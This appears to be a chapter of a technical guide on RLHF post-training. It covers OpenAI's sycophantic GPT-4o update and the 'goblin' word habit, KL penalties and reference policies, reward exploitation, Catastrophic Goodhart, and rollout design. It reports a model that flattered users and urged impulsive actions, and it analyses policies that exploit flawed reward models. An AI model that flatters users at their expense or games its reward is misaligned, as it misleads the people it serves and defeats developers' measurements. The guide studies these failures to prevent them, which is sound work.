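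### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

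The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two additions to a reward can cause a problem together even if neither does alone. Suppose, for illustration, the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.5, and two proposed additions each raise it by 0.3. Either addition alone leaves a net penalty of 0.2, so testing one change at a time finds no problem. Adding both produces a net reward of 0.1, and training starts to increase flattery.

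OpenAI has not published the weights, the scores or a run with the new reward removed, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It observed the behaviour and the results of its launch review, but inferred that the primary signal had weakened. The experiments on simulated users' approval described earlier make that inference plausible but do not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

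OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and people seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no launch evaluation tracked it, and OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

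The A/B tests were not fully independent of the new reward, because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval the reward had trained the model to seek. A model that had learned to please users at their own expense would probably pass these tests.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

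### Goblins and gremlins

A reward can also favour something nobody thought to check for. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a selectable "Nerdy" personality with instructions to use playful language.

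The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. To find out why, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

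OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as the words became more common with those instructions during training, their frequency without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding a phrase on some prompts can make it more probable on others.

Reusing outputs can then amplify the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the favoured answers happen to mention goblins, so the policy mentions them more often in its rollouts. Developers select some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the next model learns the word without any reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4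 did.

OpenAI measured the word counts, the concentration in one personality, the difference in reward, the parallel rise without the instructions and the presence of the words in the SFT data. It inferred that the reward caused the habit and that transfer and reused data spread it. The measurements fit this explanation well, but OpenAI reports no training run that removed the reward or the reused examples while keeping everything else fixed. The 76.2% figure counts datasets and doesn't measure how large the difference in reward was. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word itself.

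OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these words in Codex, its coding agent.

### Auditing each signal for a suspected feature

The comparison that exposed the Nerdy reward works for any feature that a person or program can detect, such as flattery, hedging or bullet points. The comparison requires separate scores, so a team should log every signal for every rollout as well as the total.

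1. Take rollouts from several stages of training and mark which ones contain the feature.

2. For each prompt that has answers of both kinds, subtract a signal's average score without the feature from its average with it.

3. Average these differences over prompts and multiply by the signal's weight, after any normalisation used in training. Then add the results across signals. In the invented flattery example, the three results are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.3, and the positive total gives the warning that testing each addition alone would miss.

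4. Edit the feature out of some answers, changing as little else as possible, and score them again. If removing "goblin" barely changes the score, the reward favours something that accompanies the word. Edited pairs are also the only practical method for a feature too rare to appear in many rollouts.

5. Track how often the feature appears on prompts where the signal does not apply, and in any outputs set aside for later training.

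Someone has to suspect the feature first. Comparing word frequencies between early and late checkpoints can suggest candidates, but it will miss habits like flattery that have no fixed vocabulary. For those, complaints from testers and users are often the best lead. Reading the examples before filtering any out is also worthwhile. "Frog" also came up in OpenAI's search, and most of its uses turned out to be legitimate.

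## Choosing the reference policy and the strength of the penalty

After settling on a reward $r$, a team has to choose the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the weight of the KL penalty $\beta$, which together with the reward determine the best policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

### What a reference preserves

In the earlier three-answer example, the probability of the best answer, C, rose from 20% to 53% with beta at 1. The next example uses the same rewards (0, 1 and 2) but a reference policy that rarely produces C.

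| Answer | Reference probability | Optimum, beta 1 | Optimum, beta 0.5 | Optimum, beta 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

With beta at 1, C now reaches only 8%. To bring it back to 53%, the team would have to lower beta to about 0.32, which would also increase the effect of any mistake in the reward.

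The penalty also tends to preserve the reference policy's refusals. If the reference refuses a harmless question 99% of the time, and a helpful answer scores 2 points higher than the refusal, the best policy still refuses 93% of the time with beta at 1 and 64% of the time with beta at 0.5. The penalty also helps preserve refusals that the team wants to keep.

The table sets out what the formula implies for each candidate.

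| Reference | Style and refusals | Knowledge and variety |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Keeps the assistant's tone and its refusals, including needless ones | Keeps whatever SFT left intact |
| Base model, before SFT | Pulls away from the chat format and trained refusals | Keeps the widest range of answers |
| Previous round's model | Keeps the latest style, including habits from earlier rewards | Does not restore what earlier rounds lost |
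| Moving average of the policy | Slows changes but sets no lasting limit | Slows losses but does not stop them |
| Several models | Keeps what all of them find probable | Loses what any one of them finds very improbable |
| None | Leaves both to the reward | Leaves both to the reward |

The reference policy is usually the SFT model. Whichever model a team picks, the penalty covers only the prompts used in training, so the trained policy's refusals or knowledge on other topics can change without increasing the penalty.

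### Changing the reference in DPO

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) trained two 7B models, Mistral and Tülu 2, on UltraFeedback and measured their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The models are old, but few studies have varied the penalty strength beta and the reference policy so directly.

When Mistral was trained with its own SFT model as the reference, its score rose from 7.6 to 14.0 with beta at 0.1 and to 16.3 at 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at 0.005. Tülu 2 did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. The best values of beta were well below the 0.1 used in earlier recipes, but close to the values at which training broke down.

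A smaller beta also generally made answers longer. The probability of the marker that ends an answer fell more than that of any other common token. Some tokens' log probabilities fell by an average of 10, which makes them about 22,000 times less likely. A penalty on whole answers does little to prevent such extreme changes to a few tokens.

Liu and colleagues then tried stronger models as the reference, tuning beta for each.

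| Model being trained | Own SFT model | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each policy improved only with a stronger reference model from its own family. Mistral 7B Instruct shares a base model with the Mistral policy, and Tülu 2 was fine-tuned from Llama 2. The researchers conclude that a strong reference has to be compatible with the policy, but two policies are too few to show what makes a pair compatible.

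Much of Mistral's gain may come from imitating the reference model. The stronger Mistral model scored 20.55 by itself, slightly more than the policy trained with it as a reference. The best beta in the two successful pairings was 1, which is 50 to 100 times the best value when the reference was the policy's own SFT model. A penalty that strong pulls the policy towards the reference. A team with access to a stronger related model could start training from it instead.

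### What resetting the reference does

Some teams train for a while, copy the current policy into the reference, and continue. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its exact optimum, the effect is easy to work out. The first round gives

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}.$$

The second round starts from $\pi_1$ as its reference, so

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}.$$

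After $n$ rounds,

$$\pi_n \propto \pi_0\, e^{nr/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{r/(\beta/n)},$$

which is the optimum of a single round with the original reference and beta divided by $n$. With the original reference of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two rounds at beta 1 take C from 20% to 53% and then to 80%, exactly where one round at beta 0.5 would put it.

Resets can therefore hide how far a policy has moved. In this example, the KL divergence from the current reference is 0.32 after the first round and only 0.18 after the second, but the divergence from the original SFT model is 0.92. Teams that reset the reference should also keep measuring the divergence from the original model.

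If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents add, giving $\pi_2 \propto \pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$. A mistake in the first reward model then stays in the policy unless the second one penalises it. For example, if the first reward model scored flattery too highly, replacing it with one that is neutral about flattery would leave the flattery in place, because the first round's policy, which is now the reference, already favours it.

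### Updated references in practice

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so methods that share an optimum can still produce different policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this by keeping the original reference and using a penalty of $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which has the same optimum as resetting. The schedule clearly beat a fixed $\beta$ but did not match resets. The paper's explanation is that after a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near the good answers found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty towards the original model does not. Less frequent resets worked better than more frequent ones for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise text.

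*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference during DPO. The soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's at every step, which makes the reference a moving average. The hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. The table shows results for two Llama 3 8B models. Each soft update moved the reference 80% of the way to the policy, and hard updates happened every 32 steps.

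| Starting model and test | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base model after SFT, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Meta's Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Meta's Instruct model, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

The gains were much smaller for the model that Meta had already tuned. The fixed-reference scores come from another paper whose set-up the researchers copied, so the two sides of the comparison were not treated identically. Results on older Pythia models were mixed. On both dialogue and summaries, the soft-update policy with 6.9 billion parameters lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won.

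In another test with Pythia 2.8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted GPT-4's ratings against the KL divergence from the original SFT model at several values of beta. Fixed and updated references did equally well at low divergence. At higher divergence, ratings fell sooner with the fixed reference, and at no value of beta did they match the peak reached with the updated reference. The sampled answers became less varied as the policies moved away from the SFT model, whether or not the reference was updated.

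Long runs with verifiable rewards are another reason to reset the reference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty can dominate the objective and stall training after a few hundred steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight runs, with beta at only 0.0001. When validation scores fell or levelled off, the developers often reset both the reference and the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

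The second run gives the clearest evidence that resets help. The first run had become unstable, and after a reset the scores rose again with the same settings. Later runs also changed the data, reward or number of rollouts, so the final gains (14.7% in maths and 13.9% in coding) cannot be credited to resets alone. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, 2026) also includes repeated reference updates in a stable training recipe for maths.

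### Several references, or none

A penalty can also average the distances from several references, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum. The logarithms combine:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}}\right].$$

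Several references therefore act like a single one, formed by taking the weighted geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling it to sum to 1. Combining the two references in the example this way with equal weights gives C a probability of 6.7%, compared with 11% for the ordinary average of 20% and 2%. If either reference gave C zero probability, so would the combination. The paper proposes multiple references partly to increase diversity, but this formula favours answers on which the models agree.

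Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven references from five model families. On a safety dataset, DPO with a single reference beat every method that combined references, for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, only one combined method did better than the single references, by a margin within the error bars, and several others failed with numerical errors. They measured how well the policy ranked held-out pairs, not the quality of what it wrote, and used only 5,000 training pairs. Still, combining references requires running all of them, and these results give little reason to do so.

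Dropping the reference saves memory and computation. Liu and colleagues prove that removing it from the DPO loss is equivalent to rewarding randomness (entropy) instead of closeness to the reference model. In their test with Mistral 7B, DPO without a reference scored 12.8, against 16.3 for standard DPO, and its answers were 3.6 times as long as the SFT model's, compared with 1.8 times for standard DPO. ORPO, which replaces the reference with extra training on the preferred answers, scored 14.7. It had looked better than DPO in an earlier comparison because DPO's beta was too high.

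Policy-gradient methods without a penalty depend on other safeguards, such as clipping, which limits each update but not how far the policy moves over the whole of training. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that arguments for dropping the penalty apply mostly to training that starts from a base model, which has to change a great deal. It started from a model that was already competent at reasoning, and found that a small penalty kept training stable and the model's outputs varied.

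### Why variety can disappear despite the penalty

Developers often expect the KL penalty to keep a policy's answers varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has a best policy with little variety, so better optimisation would not help. Their argument starts from the ratio between two answers at the optimum:

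$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

When the penalty coefficient beta is 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers adds 100 to the log ratio of their probabilities. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the one with the higher reward becomes about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so a weak penalty can lead the policy to produce only one of them.

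When two answers have the same reward, as correct answers usually do under automatic checks, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy whatever the value of beta, so a correct but unusual solution remains just as unusual relative to the common one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference policy might give keeps some probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that the penalty only opposes a pressure towards collapse that comes from maximising average reward. These claims seem to contradict each other, but both are correct, because an answer can keep a probability as small as $10^{-43}$ and in practice never be sampled.

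Switching to the forward KL does not reliably preserve variety, although it is often described as doing so. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding it to a reward gives a different best policy, which can also concentrate on one answer. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless regard the divergence as a neglected influence on variety. They study training with verifiable rewards, which often makes a single attempt more accurate but reduces the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

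In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3B model equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which the starting model already favoured. The formula cannot fully explain this collapse, because it predicts that the ratio between the two answers should stay the same as in the starting model. Sampling noise probably contributed, since a small beta does little to correct the ratio once it drifts.

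Their remedy changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. It takes the good answer $z$ that the reference finds most probable and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big],$$

so that all the good answers are equally probable at the optimum. If B and C both pass the threshold in the example with the second reference, C's reward rises from 2 to 3.94 and each ends up at 39%. The method deliberately ignores the fact that C was better than B.

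On creative prompts with a learned reward, this raised the score from a separate reward model from 1.28 to 1.45, and to 1.60 with the forward KL. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.9 to 4.1, and to 4.6 with the forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25, but a measure of diversity based on meaning did not improve. One risk with a learned reward is that an exploit that passes the threshold gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference policy.

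### Whether the penalty prevents exploitation

How well the penalty protects against errors in the reward model depends on how rare an exploit is under the reference policy and how much the reward model overrates it, so the same penalty can almost eliminate one exploit and barely affect another. A modest change in beta can also make a large difference. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million answers and the exploit scores 2 points above everything else, the best policy uses it 2% of the time with beta at 0.2 and 99.8% of the time with beta at 0.1.

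In experiments with learned rewards, the penalty has given limited protection against reward exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a judge model with no penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar exploitation in every case. All four weights may have been too small for these exploits, or perhaps no useful weight would have worked. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger beta kept a 1B summarisation policy closer to its reference, but the policy explored fewer good answers. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction, so it penalises an improvement as much as an equally unlikely exploit.

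The reference policy can also have the bad behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied automatic checks that accept some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a strong penalty made exploits rarer than in the base model. Raising beta to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, make a more fundamental argument. They consider reward errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an enormous error falls more slowly than exponentially. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that the reference writes an answer scoring above $t$. A policy could raise that probability to $1/t$ and otherwise stay the same. Its average score then rises by about 1 or more, at a KL cost of roughly

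$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{t\,q(t)}.$$

| Score threshold $t$ | Share of answers affected | KL cost if $q(t)=t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if $q(t)=e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

If the score distribution has a heavy tail, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in score remains. The same method lets a policy reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so its true quality is no better than the reference's.

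The theorem proves only that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. A bounded reward, such as a rubric total from 0 to 10, rules out the problem.

The two reward models they tested also appeared to have light tails. They searched for high-scoring token sequences and found none worth exploiting in this way. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Both models are now old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

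For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the paper proves the opposite, that true quality can rise without limit as beta falls. Over-optimisation still happens in practice, probably because errors are not independent of quality. If a reward model makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on excellent ones, the highest scores can go to mediocre answers that it overrates, even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Lowering beta then makes the policy worse even when the errors are light-tailed.

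The penalty is best seen as a limit on the damage a flawed reward can do. If the reference policy and beta stay fixed, the penalty restricts even a fully trained policy, so it doesn't just slow exploitation of the reward. But the limit can be loose enough to allow serious exploitation, and repeatedly resetting the reference policy removes it.

### Setting beta

Since only the ratio of reward to beta matters, a sensible beta depends on the spread of reward scores within a prompt. Suppose that standard deviation is 1 and one answer scores one standard deviation above another. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by a factor of about 22,000 compared with the reference policy. With beta at 0.5, the factor is 7.4. A team can use this calculation to choose a starting point, then try values above and below it, spaced by a factor of two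 or three.

Saving checkpoints from every run and plotting quality against KL divergence from the original SFT model is better than comparing only the final checkpoints, which would confuse the effect of beta with that of training time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared two algorithms this way across a range of penalties. It also used a judge model's preferences, because reward alone might miss differences in the text. The quality measure should be independent of training, as in trial runs of a reward model. When two settings give equal quality, the one with the lower divergence is safer.

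The alternative is to fix a KL budget and let the algorithm adjust beta, raising beta when the divergence is over budget and lowering it when the divergence is under. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used this approach. A fixed budget makes runs with differently scaled rewards easier to compare, but the budget still needs tuning. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a budget that suits short summaries may be too tight for long answers. Kwa and colleagues warn that under a fixed budget and a heavy-tailed reward, a policy may gain more reward by making its exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

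Reading several samples per prompt beside the SFT model's answers helps to tell which way beta is wrong.

| What to compare | Penalty too strong | Penalty too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference over the SFT model | Near 50%, with answers hard to tell apart | Stalls or falls while reward keeps rising |
| Length | Hardly changes | Grows, and some answers never end |
| Several answers to one prompt | As varied as before | Share the same opening and structure |
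| Faults | The SFT model's own, including needless refusals | New ones that recur on unrelated prompts |

If a policy shows new faults while people still cannot see any improvement over the SFT model, changing beta is unlikely to help, because either the reward is higher for the wrong answers or the reference policy almost never produces the right ones. More preference data would address the first problem, and further SFT would address the second.

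## Organising the rollouts

The reward, the reference policy and beta determine which policy would be best, but training can only approach it through the answers that the current policy samples. An answer that is never sampled gets no score, so the reward cannot make it more common. How a team organises its rollouts therefore affects the model's behaviour as well as training speed.

### One training cycle

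In each cycle, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a trainer updates the policy's weights. The sampling machines load the new weights before the next cycle. Large systems often sample and train on separate machines with different software. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of 80 GPUs for sampling and 16 for training.

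Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and compared many of the choices below. Nearly all the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with automatically checked answers, so the results may not carry over to a learned reward.

How fast a behaviour spreads depends partly on how common it already is. For GRPO, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts a behaviour's gain in log weight from one batch at

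$$\Delta\theta = c\, f\, \bar A,$$

where $f$ is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, $\bar A$ is their average advantage and $c$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose that 1% of answers ask a useful clarifying question, with an average advantage of 1, and 40% contain padding, with an average advantage of 0.1. Padding then gains weight four times as fast, although the reward model likes it far less. Beam's developers found that some behaviours became much more or less common during reinforcement learning. They predicted these changes more accurately when they combined a behaviour's frequency after SFT with its advantage under the reward.

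### Many prompts or many answers

A batch of 512 answers can hold 128 prompts with 4 answers each or 32 prompts with 16 each. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a group whose answers all pass or all fail gives no relative signal, because every advantage is zero. If each answer passes 95% of the time, this happens in 81% of groups of 4 ($0.95^4 + 0.05^4$) and 44% of groups of 16.

Groups of 16 look much better by that measure, but there are only a quarter as many of them.

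| Pass rate | Groups of 4 that all agree | Mixed groups out of 128 | Groups of 16 that all agree | Mixed groups out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 112 | under 0.01% | 32 |
| 80% | 41% | 75 | 3% | 31 |
| 95% | 81% | 24 | 44% | 18 |
| 99% | 96% | 5 | 85% | 5 |

Small groups give at least as many usable prompts at all four pass rates. They also use nearly all the failures. At a 95% pass rate, the batch contains about 26 wrong answers however the team divides it, and nearly every one has a right answer in its group. Groups of 4 lose mostly right answers, whose advantages would have been small anyway. The sum of squared advantages, a rough measure of the total signal, is only 25% larger with groups of 16. If the algorithm also divides by each prompt's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the sum is three times as large with groups of 16, so the choice of group size depends on the normalisation.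 Larger groups also give a steadier baseline, since the average of 16 scores has half the sampling error of the average of 4.

Scalar reward models rarely produce ties, so nearly every group gives some signal, but that signal may be mostly error. Suppose four equally good answers score 2.27, 2.29, 2.31 and 2.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, as large as those from a group with real differences. A team with a learned reward should therefore compare the spread within its groups with the reward model's typical error, instead of counting ties. Judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 are an intermediate case, because their ratings are graded but often tie.

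Khatri and colleagues tested group size, batch size and answer length by fitting each run's pass rate on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ the starting pass rate, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the compute at which a run has made half of its eventual gain. Their standard run used 768 answers per batch, 16 answers per prompt and room for about 14,000 tokens per answer.

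| Run | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| 8 answers per prompt, same batch size | 2,542 | 0.585 |
| 32 answers per prompt, same batch size | 2,936 | 0.595 |
| 512 answers per batch | 2,818 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 answers per batch | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Room for 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so the division between prompts and answers made little difference. Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling but took more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it, so a short trial would have favoured smaller batches and shorter answers, which had lower ceilings. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set continued to rise.

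A higher ceiling is clearly good when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward, it could mean more over-optimisation, so a team would have to repeat the comparison using human judgements to measure performance.

### Choosing and filtering prompts

The prompt mixture determines which skills and habits the reward can affect directly. In the Tülu 2 experiments, training on unfamiliar prompts with the weaker reward model made policies worse, so a wide mixture is useful only if the reward model can score all of it accurately. Automatic checks are less vulnerable to this problem. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and code together, it improved steadily in both.

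Many teams then filter the mixture during training. The simplest filter leaves out groups whose answers all have the same score. Such groups give no training signal, so if they make up 81% of the batch and still count in its average, the update is about a fifth as large as it would be with the remaining groups alone. Leaving out the same-score groups raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

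DAPO, a variant of GRPO, goes further and draws extra prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. At a 95% pass rate, filling a batch of 512 takes about 2,760 answers with groups of 4 and about 910 with groups of 16, so larger groups reduce sampling here. Refilling also changes the mixture of prompts. With groups of 4, a prompt that the policy passes half the time is nearly five times as likely to stay in the batch as one that it passes 95% of the time. If a team chose equal shares of two skills with these pass rates, it would train mostly on the weaker one.

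Khatri and colleagues also permanently removed any prompt once the policy had passed it at least 90% of the time, which again raised the ceiling. This works when easy problems stay easy, but it is riskier for a chatbot that already refuses every dangerous request in the mixture. A filter would drop those requests because all the answers score alike, so if later helpfulness training weakened the refusals, the rollouts would not show it. Keeping a small, fixed share of such prompts in every batch avoids this.

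With a learned reward, a filter needs a minimum spread of scores instead of a rule about ties. The prompts with the widest spread may be the ones on which the reward model makes the largest errors, so people should check a sample of the prompts the filter keeps.

At the other extreme, the policy almost never produces a good answer to some prompts. One remedy is to add answers from outside the policy. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which describes a model for operations research, reports that the policy's own success rate on a set of hard training prompts reached 37.8% with such injected answers, against 4.4% for the baseline. It also warns of overfitting, since success on validation problems fell from 49.7% to 42.7% over the last 50 updates. These problems had checkable solutions. With a learned reward, the reward model must also be able to score the injected answers reliably.

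### Temperature and length limits

At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A token with a 10% chance at temperature 1, against a single 90% alternative, drops to 1.2% at temperature 0.5. If an unusual answer depends on three such choices in a row, it appears once in 1,000 samples at temperature 1 and about once in 550,000 at 0.5. If that answer begins by questioning a false assumption in the prompt, the reward model might score it highly, but the sampler would probably never produce it at the lower temperature.

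At a high temperature, more rollouts contain odd or garbled text, which the reward model may score inaccurately. Temperature 1 is the natural default because the samples then come from the policy itself. At any other value, the trainer has to apply the same temperature when it computes probabilities, or the samples are off-policy.

The temperature also affects how well the training reward reflects the finished model's performance. Late in the training of one variant of SLAI T-Rex-V2, the reward on answers sampled at temperature 1 was still rising, but the success rate measured with the model always choosing the most probable token was falling. A team should therefore evaluate the model at the temperature users will get.

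A length limit excludes answers in a similar way. If careful answers to a medical question need 600 tokens and the limit is 400, the reward model never scores a complete one. Brief answers finish and can score well, so the policy learns to be brief, even if raters don't prefer brevity and the reward model doesn't give higher scores for it. How to score unfinished answers is a separate decision about returns.

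Khatri and colleagues mostly avoided cutting answers off. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, they inserted a phrase telling the model that time was up and it should give its final answer. A penalty on long answers did no better. Interruption suits models that reason at length before answering, since the model can stop reasoning early and still give a complete answer. An ordinary chatbot reply has no separate reasoning to cut short, so the length limit has to be high enough for the longest good answers.

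### Waiting for answers or training on older ones

In a synchronous run, the trainer waits until every answer in the batch is complete, and the samplers then wait for new weights. A few very long answers can leave most of the machines idle. Asynchronous training removes this waiting by letting the samplers write new answers while the trainer learns from earlier ones. However, the trainer then learns from answers written by a slightly older version of the model.

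In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the use of older samples with learned reward models. Their trainer used samples from the previous version of the policy, and training a 2.8-billion-parameter model was 25% faster. Of the algorithms they compared, online DPO, which samples new pairs during training and has the reward model choose the better answer, was the most robust to older samples. Larger policies were also more robust than smaller ones. Attempts to save still more compute lowered performance, so the age of samples does matter in preference training, even if a delay of one version is often acceptable.

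Later systems allow longer delays, although the evidence comes mainly from checkable tasks. Khatri and colleagues compared two designs. In the first, the samplers generate enough answers for eight updates before the trainer starts on them, so the last update uses answers from weights that are seven updates old. In the second, called PipelineRL, the samplers generate answers continuously. They load new weights as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer, so the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions of the policy. The trainer pauses if it gets too far ahead of the samplers.

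PipelineRL reached a similar ceiling with much less compute. Khatri and colleagues attribute this to less idle time and to fresher samples on average. Maximum delays of four and eight updates worked equally well.

To use old samples, the trainer usually weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the sampler chose it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. As samples age, a few of these weights can become very large. The effective sample size shows how much this matters:

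$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on answer $i$. If 511 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 36, so a batch of 512 gives an estimate about as noisy as a batch of 36.

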